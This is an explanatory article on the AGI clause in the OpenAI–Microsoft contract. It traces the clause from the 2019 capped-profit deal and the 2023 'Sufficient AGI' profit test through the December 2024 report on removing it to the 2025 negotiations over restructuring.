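# The AGI clause in the OpenAI–Microsoft contract: the December 2024 report on dropping it and what followed

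## What the AGI clause said

The AGI clause was a set of terms in the contract between OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Microsoft, its largest early investor and for years its exclusive cloud provider. It would reduce or end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines roughly as AI that does most economically valuable work better than people do. The companies agreed the first version in 2019 and changed it in 2023. In December 2024 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was discussing removing the clause. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an outside panel would check any AGI claim, and in April 2026 they signed an amendment after which several commentators called the clause dead.

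The contract was confidential for most of those years. The public learned its terms piecemeal from company announcements, leaks to reporters and finally court exhibits. These accounts differ on some points.

### A nonprofit with a capped company beneath it

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab whose articles of incorporation ruled out private gain for any person. It soon needed far more money than donors were giving. In August 2018 Sam Altman, a co-founder and later the chief executive, emailed Elon Musk, another co-founder, a term sheet for a new for-profit arm. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes the term sheet, which later became a trial exhibit. At the top, OpenAI warned that investors should view their money "in the spirit of a donation", since it might be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world".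 The nonprofit's directors would owe duties only to the nonprofit, not to investors.

OpenAI created the new arm in March 2019 as a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit board. In a statement quoted by Quartz, it said a capped return would let it raise capital and offer staff something like startup equity. Each investor could earn up to a fixed profit cap, and anything the business made beyond the caps would go back to the nonprofit's side. Fortune (2023) reported that, by the time of Microsoft's biggest investment, the company was to receive nearly half of OpenAI's financial returns until it reached its cap.

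Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In exchange, it received exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit. The investment made up 85 percent of the limited partners' contributions, which gave Microsoft an effective veto over changes to the company's structure. Microsoft added $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023 (Quartz, 2026), bringing its total to over $13 billion by 2024.

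The caps were loose. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote to colleagues a week before the 2019 announcement that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies, and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected the real money to come from OpenAI's spending on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. A cap also limits only the cash an investor takes out, and doesn't stop the investor from using and selling what the company invents. This was the larger problem for a lab that meant to build AGI on behalf of humanity, and the AGI clause addressed it.

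### The line at "pre-AGI"

In its announcement of the investment, OpenAI (2019) explained that it needed a lot of capital for computing and did not want to change its focus by building a product. "Instead, we intend to license some of our pre-AGI technologies", wrote Greg Brockman, another co-founder, with Microsoft as the preferred partner for bringing them to market. The announcement expressed the AGI limit only through the prefix "pre-". Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology", and that licensing was meant to pay for the work on AGI.

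OpenAI's website later explicitly excluded AGI from the intellectual-property licences and other commercial terms with Microsoft, which covered only pre-AGI technology. Musk's lawyers quoted that passage in their 2024 complaint, which HackerNoon republished.

It was less clear what would count as AGI, because OpenAI had described it in more than one way. In his announcement, Brockman described a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person, as if one tool had "the skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach". OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles published in April 2018, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

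The contract used the charter's standard. This became certain only in May 2026, when the 36-page agreement of 2019 was released as an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*, the suit in which Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission and Microsoft of helping. Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, quoted its definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The charter's definition differs slightly in using the plural "systems", and a lawyer could have argued that this mattered. A family of specialised models, one for coding, one for law and so on, might together satisfy the charter, while the contract's wording seems to require a single system that can do all of the work.

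The contract let OpenAI's board decide whether this definition had been met. Microsoft had no seat or vote on the board. According to 2025 press reports, if the board declared AGI and Microsoft disagreed, Microsoft's only recourse was to go to court.

Reporters have described the penalty differently. According to GeekWire, a declaration of AGI would have cut Microsoft off from future models, but Microsoft would have kept the ones already running in its products. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, describes Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology as becoming "null and void", which might have forced Microsoft to remove the existing models from its products.

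### "Sufficient AGI" and the $100 billion

When Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, the companies added a second test for AGI. The Information, a technology news site, revealed the test in December 2024, based on documents OpenAI had distributed to investors. In the passage Willison quotes, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems with the "ability to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors" were entitled. Those profits came to about $100 billion.

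The AGI threshold of about $100 billion is the sum of the maximum profits that each early investor could receive under the capped-profit structure. Nobody derived it from an estimate of what a general intelligence would be worth or could do. If the same investors had put in half as much money on the same terms, the threshold would have been about $50 billion. The choice still has some logic, because an investor whose cap is within reach has, in principle, little left to lose financially when the technology goes back to the nonprofit.

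The test required the *ability* to generate the profits, and OpenAI did not have to have earned them. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which summarises further reporting by The Information from 2025, states this explicitly and gives the test's contractual name, "Sufficient AGI". The test was therefore less clear than *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of 'AGI'* (Maxwell, 2024) suggested. Maxwell wrote that the two companies had replaced a philosophical question with a dollar figure, and many readers understood the story that way. OpenAI's board would decide whether the test had been met, using a method that Microsoft had to approve.

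Microsoft's approval mattered a great deal because an ability to earn $100 billion is a forecast, which accountants can't audit as they can profits already earned. The forecast depends on assumptions about prices, competitors, running costs and how many years the system has to earn the money, so whoever chose the method would largely have determined the result. OpenAI's revenue, before any costs, was $2 billion in 2023 and a little over $20 billion in 2025, so a test based on profits already earned would have taken years to meet. Under a test based on ability, a board with a capable model and optimistic assumptions could have argued much sooner that the system qualified.

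A second figure emerged at the trial, a projected return of $92 billion on Microsoft's cumulative investment of $13 billion, or about seven times the money. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) took it from planning documents of early 2023. GeekWire, covering the testimony of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, traced the projection to a January 2023 memo from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, to the board. Nadella confirmed the figures and added that the return could just as easily have been zero.

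The $92 billion was probably the cap on Microsoft's profit from OpenAI, rather than Microsoft's estimate of what it would earn. The Decoder gives the same figure as the maximum profit to which Microsoft was entitled at the time of the 2023 deal, and a separate estimate would be unlikely to produce the same number. If the figure was the cap, Microsoft was entitled to roughly nine tenths of the $100 billion, and all the other early investors shared the rest.

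A footnote in the memo also set a 20 percent annual increase to start in 2025. Four such increases would multiply $92 billion by 1.2⁴, or about 2.07, bringing it to roughly $190 billion. The Decoder notes that Microsoft's figure had already risen by 2025, which suggests that the Sufficient AGI threshold rose with the caps. If it did, OpenAI's target grew by 20 percent a year.

The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the contract also barred Microsoft from developing AGI of its own until 2030. Microsoft therefore stood to lose OpenAI's technology after promising not to build a replacement. Like the AGI clause, the bar was hard to apply, because Microsoft could not tell whether it was in breach without knowing what counted as AGI. Nadella testified that Microsoft had handed much of the development of its core technology to OpenAI and was "taking a massive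 dependency" on it. He called the decision to invest a "one-way door", because Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself.

### One test or two

The accounts conflict on the most important point, which is how the charter definition and Sufficient AGI fitted together. The Information's wording in December 2024, "only when", implies that the profit test had become the sole definition. WIRED reported in June 2025 that a declaration under the charter definition took effect on its own, but in July it reported that OpenAI had to meet both tests before it could withhold anything.

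If OpenAI's board had announced in mid-2025 that its newest model met the charter definition, and Microsoft had strongly disagreed, then on WIRED's June account Microsoft would have lost its rights and had to sue to get them back. That would have given OpenAI strong leverage. On the July account, nothing would happen until OpenAI also showed, by a method Microsoft had approved, that the model could earn the $100 billion, so Microsoft could block the change by withholding its approval. On The Information's account, the announcement would have no contractual effect. These last two accounts come close to giving Microsoft a veto.

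The 2019 exhibit cannot settle this. It proves that the charter definition was in the original contract, but the companies signed that contract four years before the amendment that created the second test. In February 2026 they jointly declared that the contractual definition of AGI "remains the same", but they did not disclose what it was.

The June account fits the rest of the evidence somewhat better. GeekWire, working from the court record, also describes a declaration by the board as enough to cut Microsoft off, although that sentence may only reflect the 2019 terms. The Decoder writes that the 2023 deal expanded the original clause, and that meeting the second test would have a separate consequence, the end of Microsoft's exclusive rights. The contract could therefore have had two triggers with different penalties, which sources could have described differently in good faith. Microsoft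 also pressed hard in 2025 to have the clause removed, which would be strange if it already held a veto over it. None of this is proof, and The Information was working from documents, which are usually more trustworthy than recollections, though a summary written for investors may simplify the terms.

### The charter definition as a contract trigger

The charter's definition of AGI works well enough as a statement of purpose, but nearly every word of it is too imprecise for a contract in which billions of dollars depend on whether AGI has been reached.

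The clearest ambiguity in the quoted definition is the word "most". A system might beat people at the great majority of desk tasks but be unable to change a bandage or mend a pipe. Whether it outperforms humans at most work depends on whether one counts tasks, occupations, hours or wages, and the definition does not specify which. "Humans" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the average worker or the best specialist in each trade. The phrase is easy to misread, and even Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a commentary that criticises this vagueness, attaches "most" to the people instead of the work and asks what "most people" means.

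The same commentary raises the question of whether anyone can measure if a system outperforms people at their jobs before it has done those jobs. If not, OpenAI could have AGI in the laboratory that didn't count as AGI under the contract, because a regulator or OpenAI's own caution had slowed its release. If a laboratory test is enough, OpenAI would be reporting the result of a test it had set for itself. The economic value of many jobs is also hard to measure, even for the people who pay for them.

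OpenAI's board would decide whether to declare AGI. Its directors owed their duties to the nonprofit, which was supposed to make them protect the mission rather than the share price. But a declaration would also have freed the company from its largest commercial obligation, so Microsoft had good reason to distrust even a sincere one.

Well-informed people already disagreed, apparently in good faith, about what counted as AGI. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft's own scientists wrote that it "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. A year later, Musk's lawyers cited that sentence in their complaint and argued that OpenAI had reached the threshold. Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people had hardly noticed. Nadella dismissed such milestones as benchmark-hacking and proposed a different test, that the world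 economy should grow by 10 percent a year. Statisticians outside both companies would measure that growth, which is an advantage, but the test would also have let Microsoft keep its licence for a very long time.

Other industries have met this problem and mostly solved it by choosing triggers that are hard to dispute. Reuters gives the example of catastrophe bonds, which insurers use to pass the risk of disasters such as hurricanes to investors. Early contracts were opaque, and one dispute over a 2008 hurricane took five years of litigation. Issuers have since moved to triggers such as the wind speed at a named location. Buyers of biotech companies tie later payments to whether the US drug regulator approves a treatment by a certain date.

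A vague term need not invalidate a contract. Courts have centuries of practice interpreting words like "material" and "reasonable" in commercial agreements, but none interpreting "AGI". The one trial at which the 2019 contract came up did little to clarify the term. Rocket Drew, who covered it for The Information, observed that the concept was ever-present but not discussed directly. The judge, whose question was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, told jurors that "this isn't a technical case". If Microsoft had contested a declaration of AGI, it would have been asking a court to decide something that AI researchers could not agree on.

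### Why both sides signed

The clause helped OpenAI reconcile its promise to humanity with its need for a very rich partner. Altman texted Musk in October 2020 that OpenAI could not keep up with DeepMind, Google's AI lab, "without many billions of dollars", and that Microsoft seemed the best way to get them "with the least compromise". Two years later he defended the capped-profit structure to Musk as the only way to raise the money and still be able to "give the AGI to humanity". Because the licence excluded AGI, OpenAI could sell everything it developed before AGI and still maintain that it had not sold AGI.

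Microsoft did not expect to miss what it gave up in the clause. Early in 2018 Harry Shum, who then led its AI research, told colleagues that on a visit to OpenAI he "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI". By mid-2019 Microsoft had become more afraid of Google. That June Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft lagged in training large models. The deal addressed that problem at once, while the clause depended on AGI, which Microsoft reportedly doubted would arrive before the contract was due to expire in 2030. Reuters calls the clause "probably an easy concession to make at the time", and The Decoder says everyone laughed at it.

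Nadella had a further reason not to worry about the clause. If OpenAI did build AGI, he said, "all bets are off". He seems to have meant that the fate of one software licence would then be a minor concern, even to Microsoft. OpenAI had expressed the same thought in its 2018 term sheet, about not knowing what money would be for. Both companies could sign a badly defined clause because both expected AGI to be a sudden break that everyone would recognise. They had not planned for a decade of steadily better models, with a disputed claim to AGI partway through.

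Gates opposed the investment from the start and wanted Microsoft to build its own AI. Nadella and Scott overruled him because of OpenAI's work on language models. By the 2023 round, Microsoft's stake had grown from $1 billion to $13 billion. The test the companies added that year, unlike the charter definition, needed Microsoft's agreement.

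## The December 2024 report

On Friday 6 December 2024, Cristina Criddle and George Hammond reported in the Financial Times that OpenAI was discussing whether to remove the AGI clause to attract more investment. The New York Times had already described the clause in October as a possible way for OpenAI to break its contract with Microsoft, according to Thurrott's *New Report Details Growing Pains of Microsoft’s Partnership With OpenAI*.

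Reuters summarised the article the same day, in a story available as Business Standard's *OpenAI aims more investment by removing 'AGI' clause with Microsoft* (2024). According to unnamed people familiar with the matter, OpenAI was considering removing the clause so that Microsoft could keep investing, and keep using all of OpenAI's technology, after AGI. OpenAI's board was discussing the options and had not made a final decision.

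Microsoft declined to comment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI considers removing clause blocking Microsoft's access*. Bret Taylor, who chaired OpenAI's board, neither confirmed nor denied the talks. In a statement quoted by Verdict, he said the nonprofit's board was "focused on fulfilling our fiduciary obligation" by keeping the company in a good position to advance its mission. A director could have defended either keeping or removing the clause in those terms, because removal would serve the mission if it depended above all on money but damage it if it depended on keeping AGI away from any one company.

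Reuters, The Decoder, Verdict and the trade publication Data Center Dynamics all took the story from the Financial Times, so their coverage added no evidence that it was true. The Information provided independent support later that month, drawing on its own source and documents OpenAI had given to investors. It reported that both companies were considering dropping the clause, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

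### Pricing a licence with no known end

The financial argument for removing the clause is that it lowers the value of the licence. A licence is worth more the longer it lasts, and one that expires in 2030 is fairly easy to price. If the other party's board can end it in any year by declaring that its research has passed a threshold, the buyer has to allow for that risk and will pay less.

Suppose, for illustration, that Microsoft's licence had six years left and was worth the same amount each year. If OpenAI's board had a 10 percent chance of ending it each year, the expected value would be 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁶, or about 4.2 years' worth instead of six. With a 20 percent chance each year, Microsoft could expect just under three years' worth while paying for six.

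The real discount would probably have been larger, because the licence would end just as it became most valuable. A system that can do most paid work is worth far more than a chatbot. The computing that Microsoft supplied in exchange for the licence also made an early AGI more likely, which would end the licence sooner.

Microsoft had other income from the partnership and had invested about $13 billion with the clause in force, but OpenAI now needed much larger sums. It expected to spend at least $5.4 billion on computing in 2024 and about $37.5 billion a year by 2029, according to documents reviewed by the New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *Is the Microsoft-OpenAI 'Bromance' Beginning to Fray?* Its projected 2024 revenue of $4 billion would not have covered that year's computing bill. OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion in October, but Data Center Dynamics put the cost of the five-gigawatt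 data centres it wanted at $100 billion or more.

Altman had made part of this argument in public two days before the article appeared, when Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed him at the New York Times' DealBook Summit. In the recording, *Sam Altman on the Future of A.I. and Society* (The New York Times, 2024), Altman said that OpenAI had not expected to become a product company or to need so much capital. "If we knew those things, we would have picked a different structure", he added. Sorkin also asked about reports that the Microsoft deal was in danger. Keegan, in *Sam Altman denies OpenAI’s Microsoft deal is falling apart, teases product launches*, quotes Altman's reply: "I don't think we're disentangling." Altman conceded that there were "misalignments or challenges".

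His remarks about AGI were more relevant to the clause. He said OpenAI intended "to treat AGI as a mile marker along the way", and that it had left itself "some flexibility" because nobody knew what would happen. He guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people expected and "matter much less", and that a long stretch would separate it from superintelligence.

Altman's guess that AGI was close and would change little at first gave two reasons to remove the clause. If AGI was close, the chance of a declaration in any given year was high, so the clause greatly reduced the value of Microsoft's licence. If AGI would change little on the day it arrived, there was no good reason for a large contract to change completely then. OpenAI restated this second idea in March 2025, in a blog post that The Decoder quotes, calling the first AGI "just one point along a series of systems of increasing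 usefulness". But Altman had a stake in the forecast. He was negotiating with Microsoft at the time, and the sooner Microsoft expected AGI, the more it should have been willing to pay to remove the clause.

### The restructuring plan of 27 December

Three weeks after the article, OpenAI published the plan that these talks were part of. In *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI (2024) proposed turning its for-profit arm into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, which would be OpenAI's mission. The PBC would have ordinary shares, and its directors would have to balance shareholders' interests, the interests of other people the company affects, and the public purpose.

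The nonprofit would receive shares in the PBC at a value set by independent financial advisers, and OpenAI expected these shares to make the nonprofit one of the best-resourced in history. But the PBC would "run and control" OpenAI's operations and business. The nonprofit would hire its own staff and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

OpenAI justified the change almost entirely by its need for capital. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take around $10 billion. By the end of 2024 Microsoft alone had put in more than that. OpenAI's post said that the company again needed more than it had imagined, and that investors wanted to back it but at this scale needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The post did not mention the AGI clause. Hays (2024), in *OpenAI confirms plans to become a for-profit company*, concluded that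 the special treatment of AGI and the limits on investors' returns were likely to change.

The plan required OpenAI to renegotiate nearly every term with Microsoft, because the old terms were written for the old structure. Ordinary shares have no profit cap, so the companies had to agree how many shares Microsoft's capped right to profits was worth. The 2023 profit test for Sufficient AGI would become meaningless, because without caps there would be no maximum profit to generate. The AGI clause relied on a board that answered only to a nonprofit. Under the plan, the directors running the business would also have to consider shareholders, and Microsoft would be one of the largest.

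The Information reported that the talks also covered Microsoft's equity stake, its exclusive position as cloud provider and its 20 percent share of OpenAI's revenue, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone*. Each company could trade one term for another. For example, Microsoft might accept a smaller stake in return for a longer licence, or give up cloud exclusivity if the AGI clause were dropped. OpenAI could not convert without Microsoft's approval, so it had a strong reason to offer something Microsoft wanted.

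### Whether to keep the clause

The argument for keeping the clause came from OpenAI's mission. According to Reuters' summary of the Financial Times report, the clause was meant to prevent the misuse of AGI for commercial purposes by leaving ownership with the nonprofit's board. Data Center Dynamics connected it to OpenAI's founding aim of a path to AGI that large technology companies did not control. On this view, the clause's main benefit was that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest commercial partner, would lose its claim when the technology became most powerful. OpenAI would not have to buy Microsoft out, because Microsoft had agreed to the loss years earlier.

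One weakness of this argument is that the clause restricted only what OpenAI licensed to others. OpenAI could still have sold AGI through its own products, with profits going to investors up to their caps. The protection also depended on a board that could act against Microsoft's wishes, and the events of November 2023 suggest that it could not. The board fired Altman on a Friday and announced his return the following Tuesday. In between, many employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft prepared a subsidiary to hire them, which it estimated would cost about $25 billion, according to GeekWire. Nadella and Scott also gave their opinions on candidates for the new board, although Nadella later testified that OpenAI could have ignored their opinions. A board that declared AGI against the wishes of Microsoft and its own staff would have risked the same reaction.

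Two former OpenAI employees criticised the December plan for further weakening the nonprofit. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reports that Miles Brundage, who had worked on AI policy at OpenAI, saw "red flags" and warned that a well-funded nonprofit on the side might leave the PBC free to become a "normal company". Jan Leike, who had left for the rival lab Anthropic, complained that ordinary charity would replace the mission of making AGI benefit everyone. He wanted the nonprofit to fund work such as safety research and AI governance. If they were right, keeping the clause would have achieved little without nonprofit control, because the people deciding whether to declare AGI would have been running a company for shareholders.

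The journalist Steven Levy later defended the clause on different grounds, saying that it forced someone to define AGI. AI companies often say they are close to AGI without committing to what would count. If one party to a contract loses something valuable when AGI arrives, both parties have a reason to write down a definition. But the definition that OpenAI and Microsoft added in 2023 measured profits owed to investors, and they kept it confidential until it leaked. It suited their commercial interests and gave the public no usable standard for judging whether AGI had arrived.

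The main argument for dropping the clause was OpenAI's need for capital, but this applied mostly to investment from Microsoft. With the clause in place, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a $157 billion valuation, in what Hays calls the largest venture capital round in history. Hays blames any reluctance among investors on the company's structure and profit caps. Shareholders other than Microsoft might even have gained from the clause, because it would have stopped Microsoft from using OpenAI's newest technology to compete with OpenAI after AGI. Removing the caps would probably have done more to attract those investors than removing the clause.

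Microsoft also wanted certainty, because it had built products on technology it might lose. This was a good reason to change the clause, but not necessarily to remove it. A fixed end date or a notice period could have given Microsoft time to move its products to other models. In October 2025 the companies agreed to a version of this, with fixed dates for some rights and an outside panel to check any declaration of AGI.

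The objection that the test was too vague to protect anyone was harder to answer. A lawsuit over a declaration might have taken years, while the technology kept advancing. Even so, Microsoft could not safely ignore a declaration that a court might uphold. That gave OpenAI bargaining power, but OpenAI could as easily use it to get cheaper computing or pay Microsoft a smaller share of its revenue as to protect the public. A supporter of the clause could reply that the companies should have written a better test, and the panel of October 2025 was a step in that direction.

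### How accurate the report was

Later evidence supports most of what Criddle and Hammond wrote. Their definition of AGI, with "system" in the singular, matches the one in the 2019 contract. They were also right about what OpenAI was willing to give up. Fortune (2025) reported that under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including models that reach AGI. Criddle and Hammond's sources had described a similar goal for removing the clause, although the companies took almost eleven months to agree and kept a reduced form of the clause until April 2026.

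The article gave a less complete picture of who wanted the change. In the summaries, OpenAI was considering removing the clause so that it could raise money. By June 2025, Microsoft was asking for its removal, according to Arab News' *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports* (2025). Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI may have been willing to give up the clause from the start, but only on terms that the two companies had not yet agreed.

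The most important omission from the first reports was Sufficient AGI, which The Information revealed about three weeks later. Without it, readers would have thought the board's judgement alone was enough to end Microsoft's access. If OpenAI also had to pass the profit test, a declaration was much less likely in the near future, because OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. The clause would then have reduced the value of Microsoft's licence by less than the Financial Times story implied, and removing it would have unlocked less money.

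The Information's source also said that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. This contradicts the Financial Times. If the source was right, the licence had a known end date, and Microsoft could count on all six years in the example above. The court record, as GeekWire describes it, supports the Financial Times's account. The source may have been describing what would happen in practice, assuming that OpenAI could not pass the profit test before 2030.

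## The 2025 standoff

By early 2025 OpenAI could not restructure without Microsoft's consent, and Microsoft wanted rights to OpenAI's technology that would continue after its contract ended and after AGI was achieved. The companies negotiated for most of the year and said little publicly beyond a few joint statements, so most of what is known about the talks comes from unnamed people who spoke to newspapers. Court records from Musk's lawsuit later confirmed a smaller set of facts, mainly about Microsoft's veto, the two sides' valuations and the size of Microsoft's stake.

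### What Microsoft held

An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found among the court filings, gave Microsoft approval rights over "Major Decisions". These included changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Michael Wetter, who works on corporate deals at Microsoft, testified in a deposition that the rights covered turning OpenAI's for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC). Microsoft could not tell OpenAI how to run its business, but it could stop the restructuring by withholding approval.

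Microsoft also had an acceptable contract already. Microsoft (2025) announced in January that the main terms would continue through 2030. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models in products such as its Copilot assistant, the companies would keep sharing revenue, and OpenAI's API, the service through which other firms' software uses its models, would remain exclusive to Azure. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply new computing capacity and took a right of first refusal instead. The announcement did not mention AGI, so a reader would have thought Microsoft's access was safe until 2030.

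Microsoft could receive about $35 billion by 2030 from the revenue share alone, roughly a fifth of OpenAI's expected revenue of $174 billion, according to internal projections that The Information obtained and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft increasingly mistrust each other as tensions rise* summarises.

If the talks failed, Microsoft would keep all of this. *Microsoft prepared to walk away from high-stakes OpenAI talks* (Criddle, Kinder and colleagues, Financial Times, 18 June 2025) reported that Microsoft had considered halting the negotiations and relying on the existing contract. One person close to the company said Microsoft was "happy with the current contract". Another said that investors cared more about Microsoft's revenue than its equity in OpenAI, and that the proposed deal moved revenue away from Microsoft.

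These people had an incentive to sound relaxed. Under the existing contract, Microsoft would have no claim on anything OpenAI developed after 2030 and would still be barred from building AGI itself. A person close to OpenAI told the same reporters that Microsoft needed OpenAI's technology to compete with Google and Meta. Microsoft was reducing that dependence, for instance by offering its cloud customers Grok, a model from Musk's company xAI, but it had no full replacement.

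### OpenAI's deadline

OpenAI had much more to lose from a delay. On 31 March 2025 it signed an agreement with the Japanese investment company SoftBank for up to $40 billion. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), OpenAI would receive $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion in December, but the December payment would fall to $10 billion if OpenAI had not completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall". A waterfall is the set of rules for who gets paid from a company's profits, in what order and up to what limit, so SoftBank was asking OpenAI to replace the capped-profit structure.

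Press reports put the amount at risk at either $10 billion or $20 billion. Both figures can be right. The December payment would shrink by $20 billion, but SoftBank's own commitment would fall by less because it planned to pass $10 billion of the whole investment to other investors. The deadline was also slightly more flexible than most reports suggested, because the agreement extended it to early 2026 "in certain circumstances".

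Other investors besides SoftBank had such a condition. According to Criddle and colleagues, investors in OpenAI's last two funding rounds had agreed that their equity would become debt if the company failed to convert, and they could ask for some of their money back. People close to OpenAI expected these investors to stay even if the conversion was late. But in May one of the investors had told the Financial Times that raising $40 billion "under a capped profit structure is not achievable" (republished in The Irish Times, 2025).

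The court filings support this part of the press coverage. GeekWire reports that the SoftBank financing, known internally as Project Sakura, depended on the recapitalization closing by the end of the year. Microsoft could therefore put pressure on OpenAI by doing nothing. But it had reason not to push too far, because it was a large investor in OpenAI and sold it computing. With $20 billion less in funding, OpenAI would have been worth less and bought less computing.

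### The antitrust threat

On 16 June the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour, which they saw as a "nuclear option". This could involve asking federal regulators to review the contract and running a public campaign alongside, according to Reuters' *OpenAI executives weigh antitrust accusation against Microsoft, WSJ reports* (2025). No filed complaint has come to light.

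Microsoft had some reason to worry. The US Federal Trade Commission had opened a broad antitrust investigation into the company in 2024, according to the Journal's article, quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI and Microsoft Risk Open War*. Microsoft had also given up its observer seat on OpenAI's board that year because of antitrust scrutiny in the US and the UK (Deccan Herald, 2025). A complaint from OpenAI, the partner supposedly harmed by the contract, would have given regulators a cooperative witness.

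But the threat was poorly suited to OpenAI's problem, because OpenAI needed Microsoft's signature within about six months and a federal review could easily have taken longer. Axios' *Microsoft and OpenAI play high-stakes tug-of-war* pointed out that OpenAI might also face closer government oversight. Siegler read the leak as an attempt to get Microsoft to negotiate, which seems right.

The same Journal article described a dispute over Windsurf, a coding startup that OpenAI was planning to buy for $3 billion. Under the 2023 agreement, Microsoft had access to all of OpenAI's technology, including anything OpenAI acquired. OpenAI did not want to give Windsurf's technology to Microsoft, which owned a competing product, GitHub Copilot. According to Axios, OpenAI suggested that an exception would spare both companies trouble with regulators. The purchase collapsed in July, ending this dispute,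 but the companies continued to negotiate.

### Threatening to declare AGI

OpenAI's other threat was the AGI clause. The Wall Street Journal reported in June that OpenAI executives had discussed whether they could declare AGI if a coding agent, an AI system that writes software on its own, surpassed an advanced human programmer. This claim, too, comes from unnamed sources. Fortune later reported that Microsoft was worried OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely based on one high-performing model.

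The argument would have been weak under the contract's wording. The 2019 contract required a system that outperformed humans at *most* economically valuable work, and programming is only one occupation. OpenAI would have had to argue that a good enough programming agent could automate most other jobs by writing software for them, but the definition concerns what the system does, not what it might lead to.

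Even a weak claim could have been useful to OpenAI, though. During a court fight over it, Microsoft's customers would have wondered whether its AI products would keep receiving new models. That uncertainty would have done Microsoft some harm even if it expected to win.

WIRED reported in June that OpenAI researchers had drafted a paper called "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", which proposed a scale for classifying successive stages of AI and treated generality as a matter of degree instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. Sources told WIRED that the paper could have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI, and that the relationship with Microsoft was among the reasons OpenAI had not released it. OpenAI denied holding back the ideas to protect the partnership.

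The sources' explanation is plausible. If OpenAI had published the scale with its best model on the second of five levels, and its board had declared AGI a year later, Microsoft's lawyers could have asked which level the new model had reached and why that level counted as AGI. Without a published scale, the board had more freedom to choose when to declare AGI. But labs abandon drafts for many reasons, and neither the sources' account nor OpenAI's denial is backed by documents that would settle the matter.

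### From deadlock to memorandum

Bargaining over AGI and equity was linked from at least the spring. In May, three people with direct knowledge of the talks told the Financial Times that Microsoft was offering to take a smaller stake in exchange for technology developed after 2030, according to The Irish Times. OpenAI had just dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, but it still planned to turn the business into a public benefit corporation. A senior Microsoft employee complained that OpenAI wanted Microsoft to provide money and computing power and "stay out of the way".

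Later in June, The Information reported that Microsoft was withholding its approval because it wanted the AGI clause removed, which OpenAI had so far refused to do. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, Microsoft also wanted to keep its intellectual-property rights past 2030, while OpenAI wanted to pay Microsoft less than 20 percent of its revenue. One compromise under discussion was to replace AGI in the clause with artificial superintelligence, a more advanced stage. This would probably have delayed the trigger, but the companies would have had to define an even less familiar term.

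The mood improved in July. Altman and Nadella discussed the terms at a conference in Sun Valley, Idaho, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Talks Deeper Tech Collaboration as OpenAI Eyes Google, Oracle Backing*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. On 29 July, Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Nears OpenAI Agreement for Ongoing Tech Access* (2025), citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that the companies had discussed letting Microsoft use OpenAI's latest models even after OpenAI decided it had reached AGI. Outlook Business wrote that the companies might agree within weeks.

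They did not. On 27 August, a date given by PYMNTS's *OpenAI Restructuring Delayed by Negotiations With Microsoft*, the Financial Times reported that the restructuring might slip into 2026. Three issues were still open:

- **The API.** OpenAI wanted to sell its models through Google's and Amazon's clouds as well as Azure. The API brought in about a quarter of its $12 billion in annual recurring revenue, according to City AM's *Microsoft negotiations threaten to delay OpenAI’s restructuring*. The companies were considering an exception for government customers.
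- **Intellectual property.** They had not settled whether Microsoft would get only finished models or also learn how OpenAI trained them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's restructuring stalls as talks with Microsoft over API access*.
- **The AGI clause.** Nadella wanted it gone, and OpenAI wanted to keep at least a weaker version.

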